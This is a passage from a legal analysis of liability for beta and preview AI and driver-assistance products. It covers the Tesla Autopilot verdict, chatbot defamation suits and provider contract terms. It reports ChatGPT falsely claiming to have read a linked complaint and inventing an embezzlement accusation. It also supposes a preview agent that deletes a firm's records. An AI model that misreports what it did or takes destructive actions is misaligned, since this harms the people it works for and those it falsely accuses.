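The manual did, and Bloom thought its warnings appeared accurate and clear. McGee had never read them, which would normally defeat a warning claim in Florida. But Tesla supplied the manual on the car's touchscreen, and Cummings testified that it was hard to get to. Bloom let the jury decide whether Tesla was to blame for McGee's failure to read it.

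Tesla also argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking at the road. Bloom thought the better question was whether people know it is dangerous to rely on Autopilot to prevent a crash. The name "Autopilot" and Tesla's marketing suggested that it was safe. In 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. A survey Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself, and although that is only about 7%, drivers who believe this are dangerous on a public road.

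Bloom dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for negligent misrepresentation because, as bystanders, neither had relied on anything Tesla said. They could still sue over the design and over Tesla's warnings to McGee, because Florida courts allow bystanders to bring such claims. If a preview harms a bystander, what the company told its users may therefore matter more than what it told the public.

### Evidence of what Tesla knew

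Punitive damages punish a company for its conduct, so the plaintiffs had to show what Tesla knew. Florida sets a high bar in cases about car design, requiring "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". Bloom did not cite the beta label as evidence of this. She relied on more specific evidence:

- After investigating a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Tesla confine the system to the conditions it was designed for.
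- Other carmakers had shown that this was possible, and Tesla had the technology to do it.
- Tesla had made public statements that arguably misrepresented Autopilot's risks.

A label on its own shows only that a company thought its product was unfinished. To prove recklessness, a plaintiff needs evidence of which dangers the company had identified, when it learned of them and what it could have done. In Tesla's case, that evidence came from accident investigators and engineers. OpenAI's list of ChatGPT's faults at launch was more specific than "beta", but admitting that a chatbot can be wrong does not show that the company knew it might encourage a suicide.

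The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had put off fixing Autopilot so that customers' cars could keep collecting data. Musk had acknowledged that Tesla used customers' data to improve the software. Bloom concluded that a jury could find Tesla had disregarded human life "for the sake of developing their product and maximizing profit". Learning from use can be a good reason for a research preview if the company acts on what it learns. But if the company leaves a known danger in place while it gathers more data, a plaintiff can argue that the research was a motive for recklessness.

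Only months earlier, however, a Florida appeals court had barred punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), because the system was "state-of-the-art" and met industry and regulatory standards. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because it was at an earlier stage and had less evidence about what Tesla knew. Tesla argues that the two cases are essentially the same and that she had to follow *Banner*. This may be Tesla's best argument on appeal, because a federal court applying Florida law has to respect how Florida's courts interpret it.

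### From $129 million to $243 million

In August 2025, the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. The table combines the awards Insurance Journal reported with the jury's figure for Angulo from Tesla's (2025) post-trial motion. The total for Benavides Leon's estate is Tesla's share divided by 0.33.

| | Jury's total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
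| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| All compensation | About $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | About $329 million | $242.6 million |

The share of blame assigned to McGee reduced what Tesla owed by about $86 million, but the jury also awarded punitive damages of more than twice that amount. A company can persuade a jury that the user was mostly to blame and still face a very large award for its own conduct.

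There is no good basis for crediting the verdict to the beta label. The jurors didn't give reasons, so no one can be sure what they made of the word "beta". In its motion, Tesla said that evidence about its handling of the crash data, Musk's statements, and other accidents had unfairly turned the jury against it, but it did not include the label in that list.

### Tesla's appeal

In its motion, Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. His hands were on the wheel and his foot was on the accelerator, and Tesla said that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped in those conditions. It added that more than 70 models had similar driver assistance, but only one, a Cadillac designed for hands-free driving, restricted where drivers could use it. Tesla warned that the verdict would discourage carmakers from introducing safety features that a few reckless people might abuse.

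These are serious arguments, and the one about braking is hard to answer. The car's computer had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but Tesla said it did so in a "shadow mode" that gathered data for future features and could not brake. The argument about other cars is weaker, because the Cadillac's system shows that a restriction was feasible and Tesla itself had told drivers not to use Autosteer on roads like this one.

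Tesla also stressed that it had given McGee an audible alert and four visual ones in the 75 seconds before the impact. Bloom's June order describes two visual alerts in roughly that time. The first, about 66 seconds before the impact, was a warning that the cruise control would not brake. The second came less than two seconds before the impact, when Autopilot switched itself off.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, about a quarter of what it now owes, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

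The case is now before a federal appeals court, which does not appear to have ruled. In July, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked the court to throw out the verdict against Tesla, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They argued that excessive awards hold back useful innovation. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI the month before.

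The cap on punitive damages depends on which compensation figure the court multiplies by three. Tesla argues for its own share, $42.6 million, which would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. Using the jury's full $129 million would put the cap at $387 million, well above the award. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages to its share of the compensation.

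### Applying the cases to chatbots

Bloom's distinction between instructions and warnings could matter a great deal to AI companies. "Check important info" is an instruction. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" describes a general problem, but not what might happen to someone who relies on a mistake. A court that followed her reasoning might not accept either as an adequate warning about self-harm or a missed diagnosis. But her ruling was a trial court decision under Florida law, and it only allowed the claim to reach a jury.

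Like Tesla, OpenAI did not enforce its own limits. On ChatGPT's first screen, it said the system was "not intended to give advice", but ChatGPT gave advice to anyone who asked. A plaintiff could argue, as the Benavides plaintiffs did about country roads, that a company shouldn't rule out a use in a notice while letting people use its product that way. The comparison is imperfect because a car can look up what kind of road it is on, whereas a chatbot has to work out from a conversation whether someone wants medical advice or help with a novel. Still, companies already use filters for the most dangerous subjects.

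Stored conversations could serve as the same kind of evidence as McGee's lockout records. If a chatbot company's systems have repeatedly flagged a user as at risk, the company will struggle to argue that it had no reason to do more than show the usual notice.

In other ways, the car cases are easier for plaintiffs than the chatbot cases. Nobody disputes that a car is a product, and its maker can't argue that a crash is protected speech. Benavides Leon and Angulo had also done nothing wrong, so the jury divided the fault only between McGee and Tesla. In many of the chatbot cases, the person harmed is the user. If a jury today assigned an injured user 67% of the blame, the same share McGee received, Florida's current rule would generally bar that user from recovering damages.

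### Recalls and the names of the features

US safety regulators applied recall rules to beta software. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with Full Self-Driving Beta because the software could break traffic laws, for example by not stopping completely at stop signs. That December, it recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention. Tesla addressed both problems with software updates.

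The second recall followed an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which found that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive. The agency also criticized the name, saying it suggested that the driver was not in control. Tesla still didn't confine the system to suitable roads, and the agency opened a new investigation after 20 more crashes. Cummings thought the recall's stricter suspensions would probably have prevented McGee's crash by locking him out of Autopilot beforehand.

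In spring 2024, Tesla renamed "Full Self-Driving Beta" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", replacing a description of the software's state with one of the driver's job. The new word is more useful to drivers, but it also assigns them responsibility more directly and no longer suggests that Tesla has work left to do.

Buyers have had trouble suing as a group over the names. Tesla argued that there was no proof that every buyer had seen the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reported that a federal appeals court later undid the class certification.

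California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, had more success. In 2022, it accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla had told buyers on its website that the features required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The department replied that this disclaimer contradicted the names and did not cure the violation. Tesla also argued that the department had known about the names for years without objecting.

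An administrative judge found the names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licenses for 30 days. In December 2025, the department adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to change its marketing. The department dropped the threat of suspension in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. Tesla could keep the name "Full Self-Driving" because it was followed by "(Supervised)", which made clear that the driver still had to watch the road.

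## False statements about people and the accuracy warning

A chatbot can harm someone who has never used it by falsely stating that they committed a crime. That person has usually not seen any warning, so the company has to argue that its warning changed how the user understood the statement, or that warning users was part of taking reasonable care.

### Where a warning can matter

Defamation law protects people's reputations against false statements of fact. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), filed in a Georgia court, OpenAI writes that a plaintiff there must prove a false statement of fact published to a third party, the required degree of fault, and a right to damages. A statement is published once anyone other than the plaintiff receives it, so a chatbot's answer to a single user can qualify.

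An accuracy warning could affect whether a court treats a chatbot's answer as a statement of fact. Courts ask how a reasonable reader would understand the words in context, which is why an obvious joke about a politician isn't defamatory. A company can argue that a reader who has just been warned that the chatbot makes mistakes will treat its answer as a guess.

The warning could also matter to fault, since here too it can be evidence of care or of what the company knew. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

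### Walters v. OpenAI

A Georgia trial court considered both arguments in *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025. Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights. On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State. Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-news website, asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint. Riehl was on the foundation's board, had been friends with Walters for more than a decade, and already had the complaint and a press release about it.

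Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and gave it a link to the complaint. It replied that it had no access to the internet. When he entered the link again, it claimed to have reviewed the document and described accusations of embezzlement against an unnamed treasurer. On the next attempt, it named Walters as the defendant. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and the suit did not involve him.

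Riehl realized that something was wrong. He found no news of the accusation and discovered that the case number ChatGPT had given him belonged to an unrelated case. The head of the foundation told him the story was "completely made up". Riehl never published it. The next day, he and Walters entered the same prompts and couldn't reproduce the error.

Riehl had several warnings to go on, which OpenAI set out in its brief.

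| Where the warning appeared | What it told Riehl | Specific to this answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up or log-in screen | ChatGPT may generate incorrect information | No |
| Terms of use, which he accepted again that day | Output may be wrong about real people; check it as appropriate | No |
| Below the text box throughout | "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" | No |
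| ChatGPT's first reply to the link | It could not read the document | Yes |
| A later reply, after the false answer | Its knowledge ended in September 2021 | Yes |

The two warnings in ChatGPT's own replies were the most useful because they gave Riehl a reason to doubt this particular summary. But ChatGPT contradicted the first warning moments later by claiming to have read the document.

It is uncertain whether Riehl's screen still showed the words "research preview" when he received the false answer. He had probably seen them when he opened a free account in January 2023, while OpenAI was still using the label. He moved to the paid plan on the day of the false answer, and in its brief OpenAI quotes the notice below the text box without those words, though the quotation may not include everything on the screen. OpenAI relied on the accuracy warnings to argue how a reader would understand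 the answer, and mentioned the research preview only in its account of the launch.

### The three grounds of the ruling

The court granted OpenAI summary judgment, meaning it decided the case on the evidence without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* sets out the court's three separate grounds.

First, the court held that the answer was not defamatory because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as stating actual facts about Walters. The court relied on the warnings, ChatGPT's inability to open the link, its knowledge cutoff, Riehl's experience of its errors, and the fact that Riehl didn't believe the accusation.

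Second, Walters had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. The court said that accepting this argument would impose strict liability, whereas Georgia defamation law requires at least negligence. Walters also offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done, and he didn't rebut OpenAI's expert, who described its efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. The court again counted the warnings in OpenAI's favor. Since Walters had not proved negligence, he also failed to meet the higher standard for public figures.

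Third, Walters had no damages to recover. He admitted that the answer had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can seek punitive damages.

The third ground would have defeated the suit even if ChatGPT had carried no warning. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the suit "terrible" and cautions that it offers only limited insight into later cases. The post also points out a weakness in judging OpenAI's care by industry practice, since a company of OpenAI's size largely sets that practice.

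### A reader who believes the answer

The ruling on meaning could be read narrowly or broadly. On a narrow reading, OpenAI won because this reader had the real complaint, knew Walters, and didn't believe what he read. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant has none of those advantages. On a broad reading, anyone who has seen the warning should check an accusation before believing it, so no answer given under such a warning can be defamatory. That would end this kind of lawsuit, according to Eric Goldman's blog.

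The narrow reading fits the facts better. Riehl's testimony suggests that a less informed reader could easily have believed the answer. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Riehl suspected at one point that ChatGPT had found a different, real lawsuit against Walters in nonpublic files. OpenAI argued that no reasonable user would have thought so, but Riehl suspected it even though he had used ChatGPT for months and knew that it could produce "flat-out fictional" answers.

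The broad reading also requires more checking than most AI users say they do. A court may still decide that a reasonable person would check, but the person falsely accused would then bear the loss caused by users who didn't.

Inforrm, a media-law blog, expects the ruling's assumption about readers to become harder to defend as people trust AI more. It also suggests that Walters might have lost in England because English law requires serious harm to reputation, which is hard to prove when the only reader didn't believe the statement. A court could reject a claim like his on that ground without giving the warning any weight.

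AEI (2025), a US think tank, defends the Georgia result because it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors. If a journalist repeats a chatbot's false accusation in a newspaper, the victim would have a better chance of winning against the newspaper than against the developer. This puts responsibility on the person best placed to check the accusation before it spreads. But it doesn't help a victim whose customer reads the accusation, believes it and quietly goes elsewhere, because there is no newspaper to sue.

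### Volokh's newspaper

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh had rejected the companies' argument before the Georgia ruling. In *Large Libel Models*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, he writes that a newspaper that accused a named man of child abuse could not escape a libel suit by adding that the report might be inaccurate. A general warning on the front page would help the newspaper even less.

Volokh first argues from contract that even if users give up their own right to sue by accepting a disclaimer, they can't give up the rights of the person the chatbot accuses. He then cites the old rule that someone who repeats a damaging rumor can be liable even if they call it a rumor or say they don't believe it. The law makes some exceptions, such as for a friend who passes on a warning about a dishonest employee. Volokh argues that these exceptions would be unnecessary if admitting doubt were enough to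 avoid liability.

He accepts that a label could work if it described the output as fiction, because fiction isn't presented as fact. But AI companies promote their chatbots as generally reliable, and calling the answers fiction would be bad for business.

A calculation supports his view of what readers understand. If a chatbot's accusations against people are true 19 times out of 20, a user who knows this and takes the warning seriously should still think that an accusation of embezzlement is 95% likely to be true. Even if only half were true, few employers would hire an applicant it had accused. The warning would remove the harm only if users thought the chatbot so unreliable that they ignored all its statements about people.

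OpenAI cited two rulings that gave it some support. In a federal case from Pennsylvania, phrases such as "we do not know" helped to prevent a statement from being defamatory. A New York ruling gave weight to a disclaimer about the accuracy of everything in a publication. The New York ruling is more useful to OpenAI because ChatGPT's disclaimer is also general, with the same notice displayed below true and false answers. The phrases in the Pennsylvania case, by contrast, gave readers some idea of the publisher's doubts.

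The comparison with a newspaper is also imperfect. Readers assume that a reporter and an editor have decided an accusation is fit to print, but nobody at OpenAI reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. This difference matters more to fault than to meaning, because an unchecked accusation can still sound factual, while a public figure will struggle to prove that anyone at the company knew it was false. Volokh's argument is therefore stronger on whether a warning changes the meaning of an answer. A victim must still prove fault, but can make that easier by telling the company about the false statements.

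### Robby Starbuck's suits

Robby Starbuck, a US filmmaker and political activist, has sued more than once over false statements generated by AI. He first sued Meta, alleging that its AI had falsely described him as taking part in the January 6, 2021, riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the effect of any accuracy warning.

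That October, Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements its AI had allegedly made about him in the previous three months, including accusations of rape and a criminal conviction. Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that its accuracy warnings made it unreasonable for anyone to rely on the answers and weighed against a finding of actual malice.

In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Starbuck had not mentioned the warnings in his complaint and Google had not attached them, so the judge could not tell which users had seen which wording, or how prominent it was. Google can raise the warnings again once the parties have gathered evidence, but it will have to show what was on particular screens at particular times. That was much easier in *Walters*, where there was only one reader.

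Adams also distinguished *Walters* on the law. Delaware doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, so Google can't win just by finding skeptical readers. The Georgia court had also ruled on a full record that included unrebutted expert evidence. Even in that case, OpenAI had failed to end the suit before the evidence was in. The Gwinnett County Superior Court denied its motion to dismiss without giving reasons (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*).

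The Delaware ruling is a weak guide to who will win. At this stage, Starbuck only needed a claim that could possibly succeed, and the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded discussion with Volokh, describes Delaware's rules as unusually permissive. Adams even allowed Starbuck to rely on the AI's statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it. The AI's statements about its own design are poor evidence because it also invents criminal convictions.

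Starbuck's letters to Google are more promising evidence. He had complained publicly about the company's earlier chatbot, Bard, in 2023 and 2024. He then wrote to Google's legal department twice in the summer of 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If those letters identified the false claims and reached the people responsible, Google can't say that it knew only about errors in general. A notice that the AI makes mistakes would be a poor response to a request to stop repeating a specific one.

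### Wolf River Electric

The plaintiff in another suit against Google says readers did believe the AI. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed canceled contracts in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said Google searches had led them to believe that the company had settled a suit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. Wolf River blames AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results.

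Landymore's *Pants on Fire* reports that Wolf River sued in state court in March 2025 and that Google moved the case to federal court. No court appears to have ruled on whether an "experimental" or accuracy notice protects Google in this case, and it isn't clear whether Google has raised one. If it does, *Walters* will help it less than usual, because Riehl rejected the false answer and Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm, whereas Wolf River says it lost contracts because of the false answers. A judge could still find that reasonable customers would have checked the answers, but would first have to explain why several customers apparently did not.

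### German rulings on Grok and AI Overviews

German courts have been less willing to accept that people discount what an AI tells them. In September 2025, Hamburg's regional court issued an interim injunction over a post by Grok, xAI's chatbot (LG Hamburg, 2025). Grok had claimed on X that the campaign group Campact got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state funding, and xAI offered no evidence that it had.

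The court held that users would not discount the post just because an AI had written it. Grok described its own answers as based on facts, so users would give them particular weight. The court's short order records no defense based on an accuracy notice, and a company that promotes its chatbot as factual would have trouble making that defense. The injunction was provisional, and the main proceedings were still pending when heise online's *LG Hamburg* reported on it.

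Google made a version of the companies' argument in Munich. A publisher complained that when people searched for its name with Google's suggested extra word, "Betrugsmasche" (scam), an AI Overview linked it to subscription traps. The AI had confused the publisher with other businesses. On May 28, 2026, Munich's regional court (LG München I, 2026) prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

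At the hearing, Google argued that users know they can't blindly trust AI and can check an overview against the linked pages. The court replied that someone who makes a statement isn't normally excused because others could disprove it through further research. It compared users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. German law protects those readers when a headline makes a complete claim on its own. The court added that if everyone treated AI Overviews as unreliable and checked every link, the feature would lose much of its usefulness.

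This is close to Volokh's argument and directly conflicts with the broad reading of *Walters*. The court also noted that the overview itself contained no indication that it might be unreliable. Further explanation was available only behind a three-dot menu. Google could argue that a prominent warning in the overview would change the result. Under the court's main reasoning, it probably would not, because a user who knows that an overview might be wrong has still read a complete accusation.

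The type of claim also made a warning less useful as a defense. The publisher sought an order to stop Google from repeating the statements, and German law grants such orders without proof of fault. LG München I considered whether Google should have to check an overview only after a complaint, but the publisher had complained twice before going to court. Google therefore couldn't win by showing that it had been careful or had warned its users.

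The ruling may not last, because Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). It also doesn't make every AI Overview Google's own statement for every legal purpose. Four days later, a Berlin court rejected a trademark claim over overviews that mentioned cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that those overviews largely reflected the search results, while the Munich overview contained accusations that weren't on any of the linked pages.

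### The duty of accuracy in data-protection law

The Munich court did not apply the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects people, because the plaintiffs were companies. An individual can also challenge a false answer under the GDPR, which requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. This duty applies even if no reader believed the false information and it damaged no one's reputation.

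The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this rule against OpenAI twice. In April 2024, it complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the error. In March 2025, it complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, and included correct details about his home town and the number of his children.

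In the Norwegian complaint, noyb argued that a company that spreads false information about someone can't meet its legal duty by adding a notice that the information may be false. A task force of European data-protection regulators had reached a similar view in May 2024, finding such notices useful for preventing misunderstanding but not enough to satisfy the duty of accuracy. Its report was preliminary and doesn't bind courts, and neither of noyb's complaints appears to have led to a published decision on the accuracy notice.

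OpenAI's best reply is probably that the law requires only reasonable steps to ensure accuracy, taking into account why a company uses the data. It could argue that a chatbot generates likely text and doesn't keep a record on each person. That argument is weaker when someone asks who a named man is, because the user wants facts about him. OpenAI could also point out that ChatGPT had gained web search by the time of the Norwegian complaint and no longer called Holmen a murderer. But noyb objected that the false information might remain inside the model, where a warning to users would not correct it.

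## Terms of service: what preview clauses take away

The word "preview" can have a definite effect on a customer's rights, because customers accept a contract and the large AI providers have written terms that apply only to unfinished products. A person defamed by a chatbot has usually not agreed to any terms. Ordinary terms already protect the providers heavily, though, so a preview clause can take away only the rights that those terms leave the customer.

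### Ordinary and preview terms

OpenAI's Services Agreement sets out what business customers normally get, and its *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular features. Anthropic divides its terms the same way, between the *Commercial Terms of Service* and the *Service Specific Terms*. The commercial terms took effect on June 17, 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' contracts.

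Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS (2026), covers betas and previews in its Service Terms. These override the general Customer Agreement, which AWS (2026) updated in June. Microsoft has supplemental terms for previews on Azure, its cloud service, and sets the general rules for its online services in its Product Terms. The ordinary terms for Google Cloud in the table come from ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*.

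| Provider and date of terms | Ordinary terms | Preview terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (agreement, May 2025; service terms, November 2026) | Service works broadly as documented; liability up to 12 months' payments; indemnity against intellectual-property claims | No warranty, liability or indemnity; not the same security measures or audits |
| Anthropic (commercial terms, June 2025; beta terms undated) | "As is"; liability up to 12 months' fees; indemnity against intellectual-property claims over paid use | "As is"; liability up to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower; no indemnity; may not suit live products |
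| Google Cloud (undated) | No warranties, as far as the law allows; 12 months' notice before ending a service | Test environments only, unless Google states otherwise; no service guarantee or support commitment |
| Microsoft Azure (preview terms, November 2026) | Service guarantees for many products; defense against intellectual-property claims over the output of covered products | "As is"; usually no service guarantee; generative AI previews not intended for live use |
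| AWS (preview terms, May 2026; agreement, June 2026) | "As is"; liability up to 12 months' payments for the service at fault; some service guarantees; defense against intellectual-property claims | "As is"; the same limit on liability; no service guarantee; for evaluation and not for sensitive data, unless AWS states otherwise |

Providers decide which terms apply when they name a product. OpenAI defines a beta service to include anything it identifies as a preview or by "words or phrases with similar meanings", so a research preview would qualify. The definition doesn't depend on how many people use the product or whether they pay for it. OpenAI can therefore sell a research preview to large companies, as it did with Codex, under a clause it wrote for testing and evaluation.

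Microsoft applies stricter rules to Azure previews that it calls research, experimental or early access than to other previews. Unless the product's documentation makes an exception, customers may test these only internally, must keep them confidential, and may not use them with personal data or in a live system. Google also runs some tests under a separate contract. Customers apply to become testers, and Google Cloud decides whom to accept and may add terms for a particular product.

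### What the label itself changes

The preview label makes the least difference to warranties. Anthropic and AWS provide even their finished services "as is", so their customers lose little warranty protection when they use a preview. OpenAI's business customers, however, lose a promise that the service will work broadly as its documentation describes.

The difference in liability can be much greater. OpenAI usually limits its liability to 12 months' payments, but it accepts none for previews. This exclusion is fairly new, as the warranty and liability sections of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an earlier contract, had no separate exclusion for betas. ConductAtlas' *No liability for Beta Services* (2026) records it in the version of OpenAI's terms dated January 1, 2026. Anthropic has softened its wording slightly, from saying that betas "are not suitable" for live products to saying that they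 "may not be".

The indemnities that preview clauses remove mainly cover claims that the service or its output infringes someone's copyright or similar rights. Losing them matters to a company that publishes AI-generated images or code. But they wouldn't help a company whose customer followed dangerous advice from its chatbot, even if the chatbot ran on a finished model.

A business that builds an application on OpenAI's models agrees to pay OpenAI's losses from third-party claims related to that application. If it builds on a preview, it still gives OpenAI this indemnity but gets none in return. AWS doesn't expressly withdraw its indemnity for previews. But its ordinary limit on liability exempts indemnity payments and its preview limit doesn't, so AWS might have to pay a customer no more than the customer paid for the preview.

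Previews also come with weaker promises about continuity and data. AWS gives 12 months' notice before it withdraws a major function of a finished service, but it can end a preview at any time and may delete the customer's content when it does. For generative AI previews on Azure, Microsoft may store customers' inputs and the system's outputs to check for abuse, and its staff may review material that its automated systems flag. Microsoft's undated *Preview Supplemental Terms*, a contract for one Azure preview, excluded several of the company's usual data-protection terms.

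Some of the harshest terms apply whether or not a product is a preview. Microsoft states that its online services are not designed for uses in which a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. A customer that uses even a finished service this way must cover, without a cap, Microsoft's losses from any resulting claims, including claims that Microsoft was negligent. For a hospital or a carmaker, that clause matters far more than the preview label.

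### A preview agent deletes a firm's records

Suppose a six-person surveying firm asks a research-preview AI agent to remove duplicate files from its client folders. The agent deletes four years of records, and the firm has no backup. Rebuilding the records costs $40,000, and the firm loses $25,000 in profit on work it can't finish. The firm paid the provider $6,000 in the previous year, including $1,200 for the agent.

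Even if the firm can prove that the provider was careless, the ordinary terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS all exclude lost profit, leaving only the $40,000 to claim. The table shows the most the firm could then recover under each contract as written, and the most a larger customer could recover for the same loss if it had paid $500,000, including $100,000 for the agent.

| Provider's terms | Small firm, finished agent | Small firm, preview agent | Larger customer, finished agent | Larger customer, preview agent |
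|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Anthropic | $6,000 | $1,000 | $40,000 | $1,000 |
| AWS | $1,200 | $1,200 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The real amounts could be lower. Anthropic's terms exclude lost data, and AWS's terms exclude the value of a customer's content and make customers responsible for their own backups. The firm would have to argue that the bill for rebuilding its records is a direct cost that those clauses don't exclude.

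The label makes little difference to the small firm, which would already bear $59,000 of its $65,000 loss under OpenAI's ordinary terms. The preview clause makes it bear the remaining $6,000 too. The larger customer loses much more protection, because its payments are high enough for the ordinary limit to cover the full cost of rebuilding. But it is also in a better position to negotiate, and could ask for a higher limit on previews in its order form, which takes priority over OpenAI's standard terms.

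If the firm had used an Azure preview, it might have to explain why it ran the agent on real client records. Microsoft doesn't intend generative AI previews for live use, and using a "research" preview that way would normally break the contract. The firm's conduct would also be an issue under OpenAI's terms for agents, which make users responsible for supervising an agent and for what it does on their behalf, with or without a preview label.

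The preview label makes the most difference if the provider was grossly negligent, which roughly means it fell far below ordinary standards of care. For example, it might have released an agent that it knew often deleted the wrong files, with no step at which users could stop it. OpenAI's ordinary limits don't apply to gross negligence, so the firm could claim the full $65,000. But the preview clause applies "despite anything to the contrary in the Agreement", which on its face removes that exception. If a court enforced the clause, the label would reduce the firm's claim from $65,000 to nothing.

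The surveyors' clients may also have lost money. They didn't accept the provider's terms, so those terms don't limit their claims. OpenAI's agreement gives outsiders no rights under the contract, but this doesn't stop them from suing under general law. However, US courts often refuse to compensate outsiders for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, so the clients would probably sue the surveyors instead. The provider wouldn't indemnify the surveyors against that kind of claim, even for a finished product.

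### Limits in US law

OpenAI and Anthropic choose California law to govern their contracts with most business customers outside Europe. California's Civil Code doesn't let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud, willful injury or violations of the law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's supreme court held that a company can't use a contract to limit damages for willful injury either. The court left companies generally free to limit what they owe for an ordinary breach of contract.

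In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the same court held that a mother's signed release could not protect the city from a claim of gross negligence over her daughter's drowning at a city summer camp. OpenAI could argue that a contract between businesses over lost files is different from a parent's release for a child. But the ruling still gives the surveying firm a serious argument against the part of the preview clause that would cost it most.

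Personal injury is the clearest limit on these clauses. Under section 18 of the third *Restatement*, a disclaimer generally doesn't defeat a product liability claim for an injury. Anthropic's ordinary cap covers strict product liability, but only as far as the law allows, so it may restrict an injured person's claim much less than it appears to.

A court can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term. In California, this requires some unfairness in how the parties made the contract and some in the term itself, though more of one can make up for less of the other. A standard form that the customer can't negotiate helps show the first. A clause that removes all liability for a product the customer paid for is some evidence of the second. The provider would reply that the customer could have used a finished product or kept a backup, and that a low price for early access reflects the risk.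 This reply is stronger for an optional experiment than for a preview that the provider promotes as its main product.

Customers may rarely get a public ruling on these points because OpenAI and Anthropic both require business customers to take most disputes to private arbitration. With OpenAI, whoever starts the arbitration pays the filing fees, which makes a $6,000 claim less attractive, although OpenAI allows claims in small claims courts. Even if the customer won, the clause might survive in part, because under OpenAI's agreement an unenforceable term is changed only as much as necessary to make it enforceable.

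### Consumers in the UK and the EU

European consumers have stronger protection. OpenAI has separate terms, the *Europe Terms of Use*, for individuals in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business can't exclude liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence, and an unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. Another of the Act's rules closely fits the deleted records. If digital content damages a consumer's device or other files because the supplier didn't take reasonable care, the consumer can claim a repair or compensation, even if the content was free. The supplier can limit this liability only through a fair term. A provider might argue that an online agent is a service, not digital content, but the provider would still generally owe a paying consumer reasonable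 care.

The EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms also frees consumers from a standard term that, contrary to good faith, puts them at a significant disadvantage under the contract. A 2019 directive on digital content, which is even more relevant to previews, requires digital products to be as good as consumers can reasonably expect. It covers many free services that collect personal data. A company can supply something worse only if it tells the consumer specifically which characteristic falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this when making the contract.

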